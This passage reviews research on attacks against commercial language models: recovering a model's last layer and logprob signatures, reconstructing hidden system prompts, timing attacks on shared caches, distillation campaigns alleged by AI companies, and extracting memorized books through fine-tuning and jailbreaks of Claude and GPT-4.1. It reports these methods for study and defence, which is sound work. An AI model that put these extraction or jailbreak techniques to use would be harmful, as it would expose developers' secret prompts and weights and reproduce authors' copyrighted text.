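Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate use for the layer and never expected to steal a whole production model. They presented the result as one step, and suggested that knowing the last layer might strengthen other attacks or show whether a company's fine-tuning service changes that layer. Their modest expectations have held up so far. More than two years later, nobody had extended the attack to a second layer, and the follow-up work used the last layer's geometry for other purposes.

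### Why the attack stops at one layer

The attack relies on the last layer being a plain matrix multiplication, in which doubling the input doubles the output. The layers below also apply nonlinear functions, for which this isn't true. With tanh, a common choice, an input of 1 gives 0.76, but an input of 2 gives 0.96 rather than 1.52.

Khilar studied what this hides with a toy model that has one nonlinear block below the last layer:

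$$g = \text{norm}(x + W_2 \tanh(W_1 x))$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the block, $W_1$ feeds it to 32 neurons, $W_2$ turns their outputs back into 64 numbers, and the normalization scales the result to a fixed length. The attacker can recover $g$, up to an unknown rotation, but never sees $x$.

In the experiment, $x$ varied in only 8 directions. The 32 neurons contributed as many as 32 more, so the vectors $g$ spanned 40. The 2024 attack returned a width of 40 and did not reveal the nonlinear block underneath.

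However, queries can still reveal something about what lies below the last layer. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but it needs a two-dimensional plane to hold it. Similarly, the block had bent an 8-dimensional surface so that it spanned 40 dimensions. Khilar measured the surface's own dimension by looking at small patches, which are almost flat, and got 7 to 8. In a control without the block, the surface's own dimension and the number of dimensions it spanned were close, at 62 and 64. A large gap between the two therefore suggests that a nonlinear block lies below the last layer, and gives a rough indication of how much information passes through it.

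Queries could not recover most of the block's weights. Of the 2,048 weights in $W_1$, 1,792 (87.5%) act only on directions in which $x$ had no component, so changing them did not affect the output. Khilar also added two neurons that cancelled each other, which made the block wider without changing any output.

Khilar goes too far in concluding that the attack stops at one layer because the outputs don't determine the weights below, and not because a technique is missing. The 87.5% follows directly from letting $x$ use 8 of 64 directions, while GPT-2 Small's final hidden vectors use 757 of 768. Someone who wants a working copy also doesn't need weights that never affect an answer. The exact attacks on small ReLU networks faced similar ambiguities and still recovered layer after layer. In a language model, a bigger obstacle is probably that the attacker can't see or finely control what enters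 each layer. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models to future work.

### A signature in every set of scores

Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's scores always lie in a subspace that identifies the model. Anyone who extracts the subspace can invent scores that fit it, so this fingerprint is easy to forge. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) proposed a stricter test based on normalization, which forces genuine scores to lie on the model's ellipsoid as well, the stretched sphere that its last layer produces.

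A model might have two hidden numbers and a last layer that doubles the first and keeps the second. The hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) has length one and gives the scores (1.2, 0.8). To check these scores, a verifier halves the first to recover the hidden vector and confirms that 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A forger who guesses (1.2, 0.9) fails because the same check gives 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.17.

The researchers tested this on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They forged the older fingerprint by adjusting each model's scores to fit the subspaces of the others. The true source's scores were still several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipsoid than any other model's scores. The test needed only one set of scores, and it could distinguish the final version of one model from the version saved just before it.

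To forge this signature by any known method, an attacker must first work out the ellipsoid, which takes far more data than finding the width. The researchers estimated the cost at OpenAI's prices of September 2025:

| Model | Width | Sets of scores needed | Cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
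| Llama 3 70B, if priced like GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

A query cost of a thousand dollars would deter few attackers, so babbage-002 is protected mainly by the computation needed to recover its ellipsoid from the outputs. The researchers recovered the ellipsoid of a model with a million weights and a width of 64. Extrapolating from widths of up to 256, they estimate that a typical model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they warn against relying too much on that figure.

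They suggest that the law could require companies to deposit their ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the company denied producing it, the third party could check the answer's scores against the ellipsoid. The check would require scores for thousands of tokens at each position, which ordinary users don't receive. The deposited ellipsoid would also reveal the last layer up to a rotation, which is more than the 2024 attack recovered from babbage. Nobody has tried the scheme on a production model.

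### When the API shows only the order

An API could hide the scores and show only how the tokens rank. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that even the ranking reveals a good deal about the model.

A narrow last layer can't rank tokens in every possible order. A random layer with seven tokens and a width of three can produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings, and in a real model the share is close to zero. A full ranking therefore identifies its model. After a single extra training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, Pythia 70M could no longer produce any of the original model's full rankings that the researchers tested.

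They also prove that finding a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard, and probably harder still. This result concerns the worst case, so the problem may be easier for some models. In a small experiment, they tried five times to fit a new matrix to 48 rankings from a secret one. Three attempts succeeded, but none of the resulting matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings.

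An approximate copy of the last layer is much easier to get. The researchers treated each ranking as a list of numbers and applied the decomposition from the 2024 attack, which revealed Pythia 70M's width and a rough version of its last layer. The method assumes that every token's score varies by about the same amount from prompt to prompt, which was nearly true, and that hidden vectors follow a bell curve, which was only roughly true.

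The block-list of banned tokens proposed as a defence in 2024 still exposes the model's ranking of tokens, because a customer can ban each top choice in turn and read off the ranking without logprobs. How much the ranking reveals depends on its length. For Pythia 70M, rankings of more than about 370 tokens served as a signature, but the recovered layer was less accurate than a sibling model's layer until the rankings reached about 16,000 tokens. A block-list limited to 300 tokens, OpenAI's limit for logit bias, would therefore reveal very little about the weights. These experiments too used only open models.

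### Recovering a hidden prompt

Logprobs also contain information about the text that came before them. Many products start each conversation with a system message that developers often want to keep secret. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the target model's logprobs.

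Earlier methods used the scores of every vocabulary token at a single output position. Because those scores lie in a small subspace, Nazir and colleagues could replace them with a much shorter list without losing information. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they would need about 4,600 scores per position instead of 100,277. This let them include 16 or 32 positions, which helps because a chat model often reveals part of its prompt only later in the answer.

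They trained on two million prompts and tested on open Llama models. For Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 51% of ordinary prompts word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method that used logprobs. On requests for program code, the rate rose from 17% to 60%. For Llama 3, they recovered only 33% of ordinary prompts.

System messages, the main reason for wanting such a method, were much harder to recover. The recovered text scored 34 to 38 out of 100 for word overlap, compared with 89 for ordinary prompts. Further training on 50 examples raised the system-message scores to between 44 and 51.

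Nazir and colleagues call the attack relatively inexpensive, which is fair for one prompt once the second model is trained, but training that model takes far more queries. Their attempts to reuse a trained model on a different target worked poorly, so an attacker would have to collect new examples from each product. For a model as wide as gpt-3.5-turbo, two million prompts with 16 positions each would require about 147 billion scores, or some 37 billion queries at four scores per query. An attacker could make do with fewer examples, but the attack is still far from practical against a commercial service.

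### What response times revealed

One later study, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), did obtain new facts from commercial systems by measuring how long they took to reply. It examined prompt caching, in which a company stores its work on a prompt and reuses it to reply faster when the same text arrives again. If one customer's prompt speeds up another's request, the cache is shared, and an attacker can test guesses about what other people have sent.

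The Stanford team used statistical tests to separate this effect from ordinary variation in speed. *From Models to Services*, a survey of the field by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), reports that the team audited 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024. They detected caching at eight and caches shared between users at seven, including OpenAI.

Gu and colleagues also used timing to find evidence that one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search, is a decoder. This was not publicly known. In a decoder, the design used for chat models, each token depends only on the tokens before it, so a company can reuse its work on an opening even if the ending changes. In an encoder, each token depends on the whole text, so a new ending makes the stored work useless. The finding is small compared with 100 million weights, but it required neither logprobs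 nor a logit bias.

### Hiding the width with noise

Companies could also add noise to the scores. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) looked for noise that hides a model's width with little harm to its answers.

In tests, averaging the responses to about 40 repetitions of each prompt defeated noise that was generated afresh for each query. The defense instead calculates the noise from a secret key and the model's hidden vector, so the same prompt always gets the same noise. Basing the noise on the last few tokens would be simpler, but an attacker could then get identical noise for different prompts by ending them all with the same words.

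Their preferred version first passes the scores through a function called softplus, $\log(1 + e^x)$, after multiplying them by a random factor between 1 and 4. This keeps the tokens in order and widens the gaps between the high-scoring ones, so the noise added afterwards rarely changes the top choices. They tested it on Mistral-7B and measured quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects:

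| Change to the scores | MMLU score | Probability moved to other tokens | Width hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78 | 0% | No |
| Random noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.28 | 14% | Yes |
| 3 added to a tenth of tokens | 44.75 | 47% | Yes |
| Softplus alone | 57.78 | 48% | No |
| Softplus, then random noise on a quarter of tokens | 56.55 | 50% | Yes |

Softplus with noise lowers the exam score by only 1.2 points, and Boyle and colleagues describe it as preserving quality. But an exam depends mostly on the top choice, and the third column shows that half of the probability has moved. A customer who uses logprobs to judge how certain the model is would get badly distorted numbers, and anyone who samples at a normal temperature would get different text. Plain noise distorts the probabilities much less.

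These results seem to contradict Khilar, who could still find the width when the noise was as large as the scores. This is probably because the directions in Khilar's toy model were about equally strong, while a real model has many weak ones that noise can hide. Boyle and colleagues also used only 10,000 prompts. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so the weak ones might become detectable again with many more prompts, at least where the noise is simply added. OpenAI and Google have already blocked the cheap way to get the scores, so few companies have much reason to accept these drawbacks.

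### Copying behaviour instead of weights

Carlini and colleagues left open whether exact stealing threatens developers more than distillation does. The two have little in common in practice:

| | Exact stealing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker collects | Scores for thousands of chosen tokens | Ordinary written answers |
| What the attacker gets | One layer, which can't run alone | A complete model that imitates the original |
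| How the company can stop it | Restrict two API settings | Detect and ban the accounts |
| How outsiders know it works | OpenAI confirmed the results | Experiments on imitation, plus companies' allegations |

Research on how well distillation works is mixed. The 2020 imitations of commercial translation services came very close to the originals. Gudibande and colleagues later found that models trained on a chatbot's answers pick up its style but rarely its knowledge or abilities. Citing this experiment, Zhou and colleagues conclude in their survey that imitation poses a limited threat to the most advanced models, though the companies that sell those models disagree.

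OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new, disguised ways to get around its defences.

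On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own account, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes one campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google normally shows users only a summary of that reasoning. Google says it recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It also says that some of its defences can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse.

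The largest numbers come from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude:

| Company accused | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
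| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

DeepSeek, the company most often named in this dispute, accounts for about 1% of the total. Some of its alleged prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make good training material. Others asked Claude to grade answers, so that the grades could guide another model's training. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. It also describes resellers who spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

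All of this comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic identified those responsible from internet addresses, payment methods and other records that outsiders can't inspect, so Fortune (2026) reported its claims as allegations. Anthropic also uses these claims to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

Some later summaries are less careful. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, lists Google among the companies that have accused Chinese firms, but Google's report attributes the copying to researchers and private companies around the world and names none of them. An article in Just Security treats it as clear that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". The number of exchanges can't establish that, because it doesn't measure how much a company's model improved as a result.

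### The greater threat to developers

Even with these doubts, distillation is the greater threat. Sixteen million exchanges is fewer than the 20 million queries that Carlini and colleagues give as the upper limit for ada's last layer. Their queries recovered about 50 million weights of an obsolete model, which do nothing by themselves. A similar number of full answers on coding and tool use is a large training set for the abilities that companies charge for.

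Distillation is also harder to stop. OpenAI and Google could block the cheap version of the 2024 attack by preventing customers from using two settings together, but they can't withhold written answers from paying customers. Each request may look harmless, so the company has to spot patterns across thousands of accounts. Signatures don't help prove such copying, because a model trained on another's answers has its own last layer, which gives its scores a different signature.

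The size of the threat is uncertain. According to ASIS International, the White House official Michael Kratsios warned in an April 2026 memo that foreign companies could use distillation to release cheap products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks". This is consistent with the finding that imitation can look better than it is. But the prompts Anthropic describes were aimed at narrow skills, which the translation experiments suggest are the easiest to copy. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies could do that for the models in question.

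## 2024 to 2026: extraction after the patches, from fine-tuning to whole books

OpenAI's patches blocked the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT but left the memorized text in the model. In the 2025 conference version of their study, Nasr and colleagues describe another way to extract it, using OpenAI's own paid fine-tuning service.

### Fine-tuning the chat behaviour away

The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sample texts until the models went back to continuing documents instead of answering a user. They then prompted each model with 1,000 five-token snippets from Wikipedia and searched for the output in the comparison corpus they had built for the ChatGPT attack. The table shows the share of output tokens that belonged to memorized strings, with two figures for each model after fine-tuning because the result depended on the sample texts.

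| Model | Before | After, less effective samples | After, more effective samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| LLaMA-2 Chat 70B | 0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

With the better samples, 24% of GPT-3.5's answers and 20% of GPT-4's contained a memorized string. The fine-tuning experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 test needed special access, which OpenAI granted along with free credits.

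A model might repeat the samples it was fine-tuned on, so the researchers excluded the few matches that also occurred in them. When fine-tuned on the better samples, GPT-3.5 repeated no 50-token passages from them, and GPT-4 repeated 94 out of 195,382, all from meaningless lists of letter pairs.

The paper gives the rise for GPT-3.5 as 210-fold in one place and over 900-fold in another. The first figure compares 16.87% with the 0.08% in the table. The second seems to use the rate of about 0.02% from the team's earlier and much larger test of the same model. Dividing by exactly 0.02% gives 844, so the unrounded rate was presumably a little lower. Neither multiple is very reliable. The 0.08% comes from about three answers out of 1,000, and one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio a lot, so the rate after fine-tuning is a much more reliable figure than either multiple.

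Meta released LLaMA-2's base model as well as its chat model, which allows a comparison that isn't possible with OpenAI's models. The base model's rate was 4.11%, so fine-tuning the chat model recovered only about a third of that rate. OpenAI's models may likewise have memorized more than this attack could extract.

### Asking for a particular text

A fine-tuned model continues the text it receives, so an attacker can give it the start of a chosen document and ask for the rest. The repeated-word attack gave the attacker no control over which text came out.

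Nasr and colleagues first tested the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on strings they knew it had memorized, because they had extracted them earlier. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for more than 75% of them. They then tried excerpts from published books, with prompts averaging 315 tokens. GPT-3.5 supplied the next 50 tokens for about 4% of the excerpts and GPT-4 for about 6%. The rates are at least this high for excerpts that were in the training data, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many were.

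They also tested articles that the *New York Times* had listed in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. A fine-tuned GPT-4 reproduced the next passage of many of these articles when given the title and first 400 characters. It did less well on random *Times* articles from the same period, probably because the newspaper had picked articles the models could reproduce.

GPT-3.5 appeared to have a filter that cut off answers when they began to reproduce an article from the lawsuit, but the fine-tuned GPT-4 did not. OpenAI had again blocked an exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability. The researchers expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to patch without major changes to the fine-tuning service, which OpenAI has since begun to close.

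### A small leak from Gemini

Nasr and colleagues also tried the repeated-word attack on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs were copied text, which came from 23 documents. The test cost $113, while an earlier $200 attack on ChatGPT had extracted far more.

The low yield is less surprising than it looks, because a model can diverge without leaking memorized text. The open model Pythia 1.4B diverged in 85% of attempts but reached memorized text in fewer than 0.05%. A Google DeepMind researcher ran the Gemini experiments, so the company was testing its own product. Google had released Gemini after the attack became public, and the model still leaked a small amount.

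### From passages to novels

The passages from the fine-tuned models had a median length of about 500 characters, less than a typical page of a novel. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, a team based at Stanford University tried to extract entire books from four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3. Until December 2025, one of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models.

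They picked eleven books that are in copyright in the United States, including two Harry Potter novels, *1984*, *The Hobbit* and *The Hunger Games*, and two that are not, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The sample was far from random, because the team mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was known to have memorized well. That information came from an early version of *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured 200 books and found that the amount memorized varies enormously between books and between models.

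The procedure had two phases. The researchers first gave the model a short passage from the start of the book and asked it to continue. If the continuation at least roughly matched the book, they then repeatedly asked the model to go on, without supplying any more of the text. They stopped when the model refused or wrote that the book had ended, or when they reached a fixed number of requests.

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. The researchers had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1.

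The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data cutoffs of all four models. The first phase failed every time. It also failed on all four models for one of the older books, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*.

### Counting near-copies

The usual rule, an exact match of 50 tokens, works badly for a whole novel. A model may reproduce a chapter almost perfectly but change a comma or drop a word here and there, which breaks the match into pieces. The Stanford team therefore used a measure it called near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall. If $m$ is the number of words in long, nearly exact passages and $|B|$ is the number of words in the book, then

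$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

To find $m$, a program looks for runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and in the output. It joins runs that are close together and discards short ones, then repeats both steps, allowing wider gaps between joined runs and requiring a longer minimum length.

Suppose a story has 2,000 words and the model's version shares five runs of words with it. Run A has 60 words, run B has 35, and run C has 25. Run B follows A after one changed word, and run C follows B after six changed words. Run D has 80 words and run E has 12, and each stands alone in a long stretch of new text.

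| Step | Runs left |
|---|---|
| Join runs at most 2 words apart | A+B (95), C (25), D (80), E (12) |
| Discard runs under 20 words | A+B (95), C (25), D (80) |
| Join runs at most 10 words apart | A+B+C (120), D (80) |
| Discard runs under 100 words | A+B+C (120) |

The score is 120 divided by 2,000, or 6%. The program doesn't count the changed words inside a joined passage, and it discards run D, although nobody would write the same 80 words by chance. The measure is deliberately strict, and it misses passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order.

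With open models, researchers can measure near-copies more precisely, because they can see the probability of every token. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. They prompted a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights and compared three of its likely continuations with the real text:

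| Continuation | Probability | Exact copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 14.8% | No, but nearly |
| Second | 14.3% | Yes |
| Third | 6.7% | No, but nearly |

The model writes an exact copy of the passage about one time in seven, and an exact or nearly exact copy more than one time in three. A test that checks only whether the most likely continuation is an exact match misses this memorization.

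A passage has too many near-copies to add up the probability of every one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has over a trillion versions with at most two tokens replaced. Sampling is also slow, since a reliable estimate for a passage that comes up once in a thousand attempts takes about 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues instead kept the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step and added up the probabilities of the finished ones that closely matched the original. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability of a near-copy, using about as much computation as 20 samples.

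They applied it to OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, and counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least one in a thousand. Counting near-copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% under exact matching to 2.57%. For some passages, the probability rose from zero to over 85%. The method needs scores that commercial APIs mostly don't return, so the Stanford team had to judge its four models by their written output.

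### What came out

These were the results for the first Harry Potter novel. The costs are for the second phase only.

| Model | Jailbreak needed | nv-recall | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

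A table in the paper's appendix lists slightly lower scores for the same runs (92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%), but the difference doesn't affect the conclusions.

Claude was expensive because each request to continue also included the text so far. For this book, it generated about 118,000 tokens but processed 29 million tokens of input. GPT-4.1 was cheap because it refused early, as the technology news site The Decoder points out. It stopped at the end of the first chapter.

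Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. It returned 70% of *The Hobbit*, 36% of *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* and 33% of *The Hunger Games*. But of the 41 experiments in the appendix on books other than the first Harry Potter novel, 33 scored 10% or less, and several scored zero.

Even a low percentage of a long book can be a lot of text, such as the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok, which is about 3,700 words. Claude reproduced a high percentage of *The Great Gatsby*, but its version repeated long passages and would need editing.

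The models also wrote thousands of words that matched no passage in the book but reused its characters, plot and themes. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the opening of *A Game of Thrones*. The researchers left this text out of their scores and did not study it systematically. It could still matter in court, because copyright covers more than word-for-word copying.

### Why the scores are not a ranking

The researchers warn against using these figures to compare the models. They adjusted the settings separately for each model, mostly ran each book once and usually reported the run that recovered the most text, so Claude's higher scores don't prove that it memorized more than the others.

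The GPT-4.1 results show how misleading a ranking could be. The team recovered more of the books when it restarted at each chapter, which required more of the original text. In ChatGPT's web app, the researchers got the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they couldn't reliably do through the API. The 4.0% for Harry Potter therefore measures how soon the model refused under one procedure, and is weak evidence of how much of the book is in the weights.

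A few opening words can't account for tens of thousands more in the right order, so the extraction is evidence of memorization even though the attacker must already have the book's opening. The researchers acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a novel, and the attacker could buy the rest of the book for much less than $120. Needing the opening does limit the method's threat to privacy, because someone looking for a stranger's emails usually doesn't have the first lines to type in. The repeated-word attack didn't need any of the original text, which made it more worrying for private data even though it produced much shorter passages.

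### How the companies responded

The team notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025, and three of the four acknowledged the report. When the usual 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The team published its findings in January 2026.

This was a weaker response than OpenAI's to the repeated-word attack. The companies did have safeguards. Google's API sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, Grok refused to continue *1984* after 23 requests, and GPT-4.1 always refused eventually. But in the second phase, the attacker asks the model to continue a text, which novelists and students do every day. A company can't ban that request as easily as it banned repeating "poem" forever, so it has to recognize the book in the output.

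### Books without their opening words

Later work did not need to prompt the model with a book's opening. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reported experiments on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers fine-tuned each model to turn plot summaries into prose, then gave it summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 writers.

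Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no matching run longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words.

That percentage comes from a much more generous measure than nv-recall. Liu and colleagues took 100 answers for every excerpt of 300 to 500 words and counted each word of the book that fell in a matching run of at least five words. The average was 48.5% when they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others. About three quarters of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of more than 50, which is under 3% of the average book. Their tests with unrelated books suggest that chance explains only a small part of the short matches, but a reader could not piece a novel together from those matches.

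The results for the most heavily memorized books hold up much better:

| Book and model | Covered by runs of 5 words or more | Covered by runs of over 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |

Liu and colleagues stress that their prompts contained no text from the books except phrases that slipped into the summaries, and they discounted those phrases. This is an advance on the Stanford procedure. But they had GPT-4o write the summaries from small pieces of the book, so an attacker repeating this would still need a copy or very detailed notes.

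In the study, fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels made the models reproduce text from books by more than 30 other writers. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, while machine-written stories had little effect. The models can't have learned *The Handmaid's Tale* from Woolf's novels, so they must have memorized it in pre-training. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on text from the original training data reactivates the models' memorization of other text in that data.

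They could check this on Llama 3.1 405B because Meta released both the base and chat versions. The base model reached 92% on their measure. The chat version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised that to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Training the model as an assistant had suppressed the memorized text without removing it, as Nasr and colleagues had found with ChatGPT.

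The three commercially offered models had also memorized much the same passages, which points to shared training data. Liu and colleagues argue that this data included complete pirated books, since 80 of the 81 titles are in one of two well-known pirate collections. They add that about 90% of the extracted runs over 150 words have no exact match in two huge collections of web text, but that share fell to about 13% when they ignored capitals and punctuation. Pirated copies are a plausible source, but more of the text could have come from the web than the exact-match figure suggests.

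### Is the model itself a copy?

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than one hundred pending lawsuits accuse generative AI of copyright infringement. Extraction matters to two of the main disputes: whether a model that has memorized a book is itself a copy of it, and whether US law excuses the copying done in training as fair use.

The companies have denied that their models contain copies. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". This is right about the file format, since the weights are numbers and not readable text, but the book experiments contradict it as a general claim about what users can extract.

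In the legal article *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and Grimmelmann propose that a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. On their view, such a model is a copy under copyright law. This holds whether or not anyone has asked for the text, and whether or not the person asking meant to cause trouble, because the memorization happened in training.

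In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions on whether a model stored its training data. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, a Munich court held that training had stored song lyrics in the model's parameters and that this infringed copyright. It held that reproducing the lyrics unchanged in an answer was a further infringement. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was appealing. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London found no infringement in an image generator, reasoning that the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained".

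The two rulings concern different kinds of model and different evidence, so they don't contradict each other as directly as it may seem. Liu and colleagues think proof of memorization might have changed the outcome in London. They also point out that if the weights contain copies, a developer that trained its model lawfully in one country could still face claims in every country where it distributes the model.

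Lemley and Cooper think US courts applying current law will most likely take a practical approach and treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Both have a stake in the subject. Lemley used to represent AI companies, including Anthropic and Meta, in several of these cases, and Cooper took part in the Stanford book experiments.

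Under their test, the result would depend heavily on the details of the attack. Gemini produced three quarters of a Harry Potter novel for $2.44 after a plain request, which is a fairly straightforward method. Claude produced more of the book, but only after a jailbreak and at a cost of $120. One model might therefore count as containing a copy of the book while the other would not, and a company could change the answer by improving its filters without changing the model's weights.

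### Fair use and missing evidence

In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted the fair use defence for training on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Liu and colleagues say a key factor in both cases was the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the plaintiffs' books. The Stanford team began its experiments about two months later and extracted nearly all of two copyrighted novels from a version of Claude, the model at issue in *Bartz*. By then, *Bartz* was moving toward a settlement, which followed a separate ruling that fair use did not resolve the claims over pirated copies.

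The new evidence doesn't overturn either decision, since it concerns particular books and models, but later plaintiffs can look for similar evidence. Fair use depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original, and a chatbot that recites a book could compete with it.

Liu and colleagues compare this to the lawsuits over Google Books, which scanned whole libraries but showed readers only snippets. The authors who sued feared that hackers would steal the scans, but the courts considered that risk hypothetical because Google's security was good. If a language model's safeguards are easy to bypass, the same reasoning could count against its developer. Similarly, the US Copyright Office said in a May 2025 report that effective limits on a model's output make fair use easier to defend.

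The same issue is central to the *New York Times* case. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of millions of its articles, as Sumner recounts in *The Model Cannot Hold*, an essay on memory in people and machines. OpenAI replied the next month that regurgitation was a rare bug it was working to eliminate, and accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts to cause it.

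Both sides can cite the research. Ordinary prompts rarely bring out training text, and most of the attacks described here took deliberate effort. But researchers have found regurgitation in every large model they tested, so "bug" is a poor word for it. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) mentions a rate of 0.00012%, which is disputed in court. Even if a rate that low is right for everyday use, it is an average, so an author can't use it to predict whether a model will reproduce a particular book.

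The case is now part of a larger group of lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, where fair use remains undecided. On 29 October 2026, Matthew Sag asked the court to accept his arguments in OpenAI's favour (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026). He argues, among other things, that judges should look at what a model outputs under realistic conditions. That would exclude outputs from a jailbroken Claude, and probably from any model fine-tuned to extract books. It is less clear whether it would exclude those from Gemini, which needed only the opening of a novel and 171 requests to continue.
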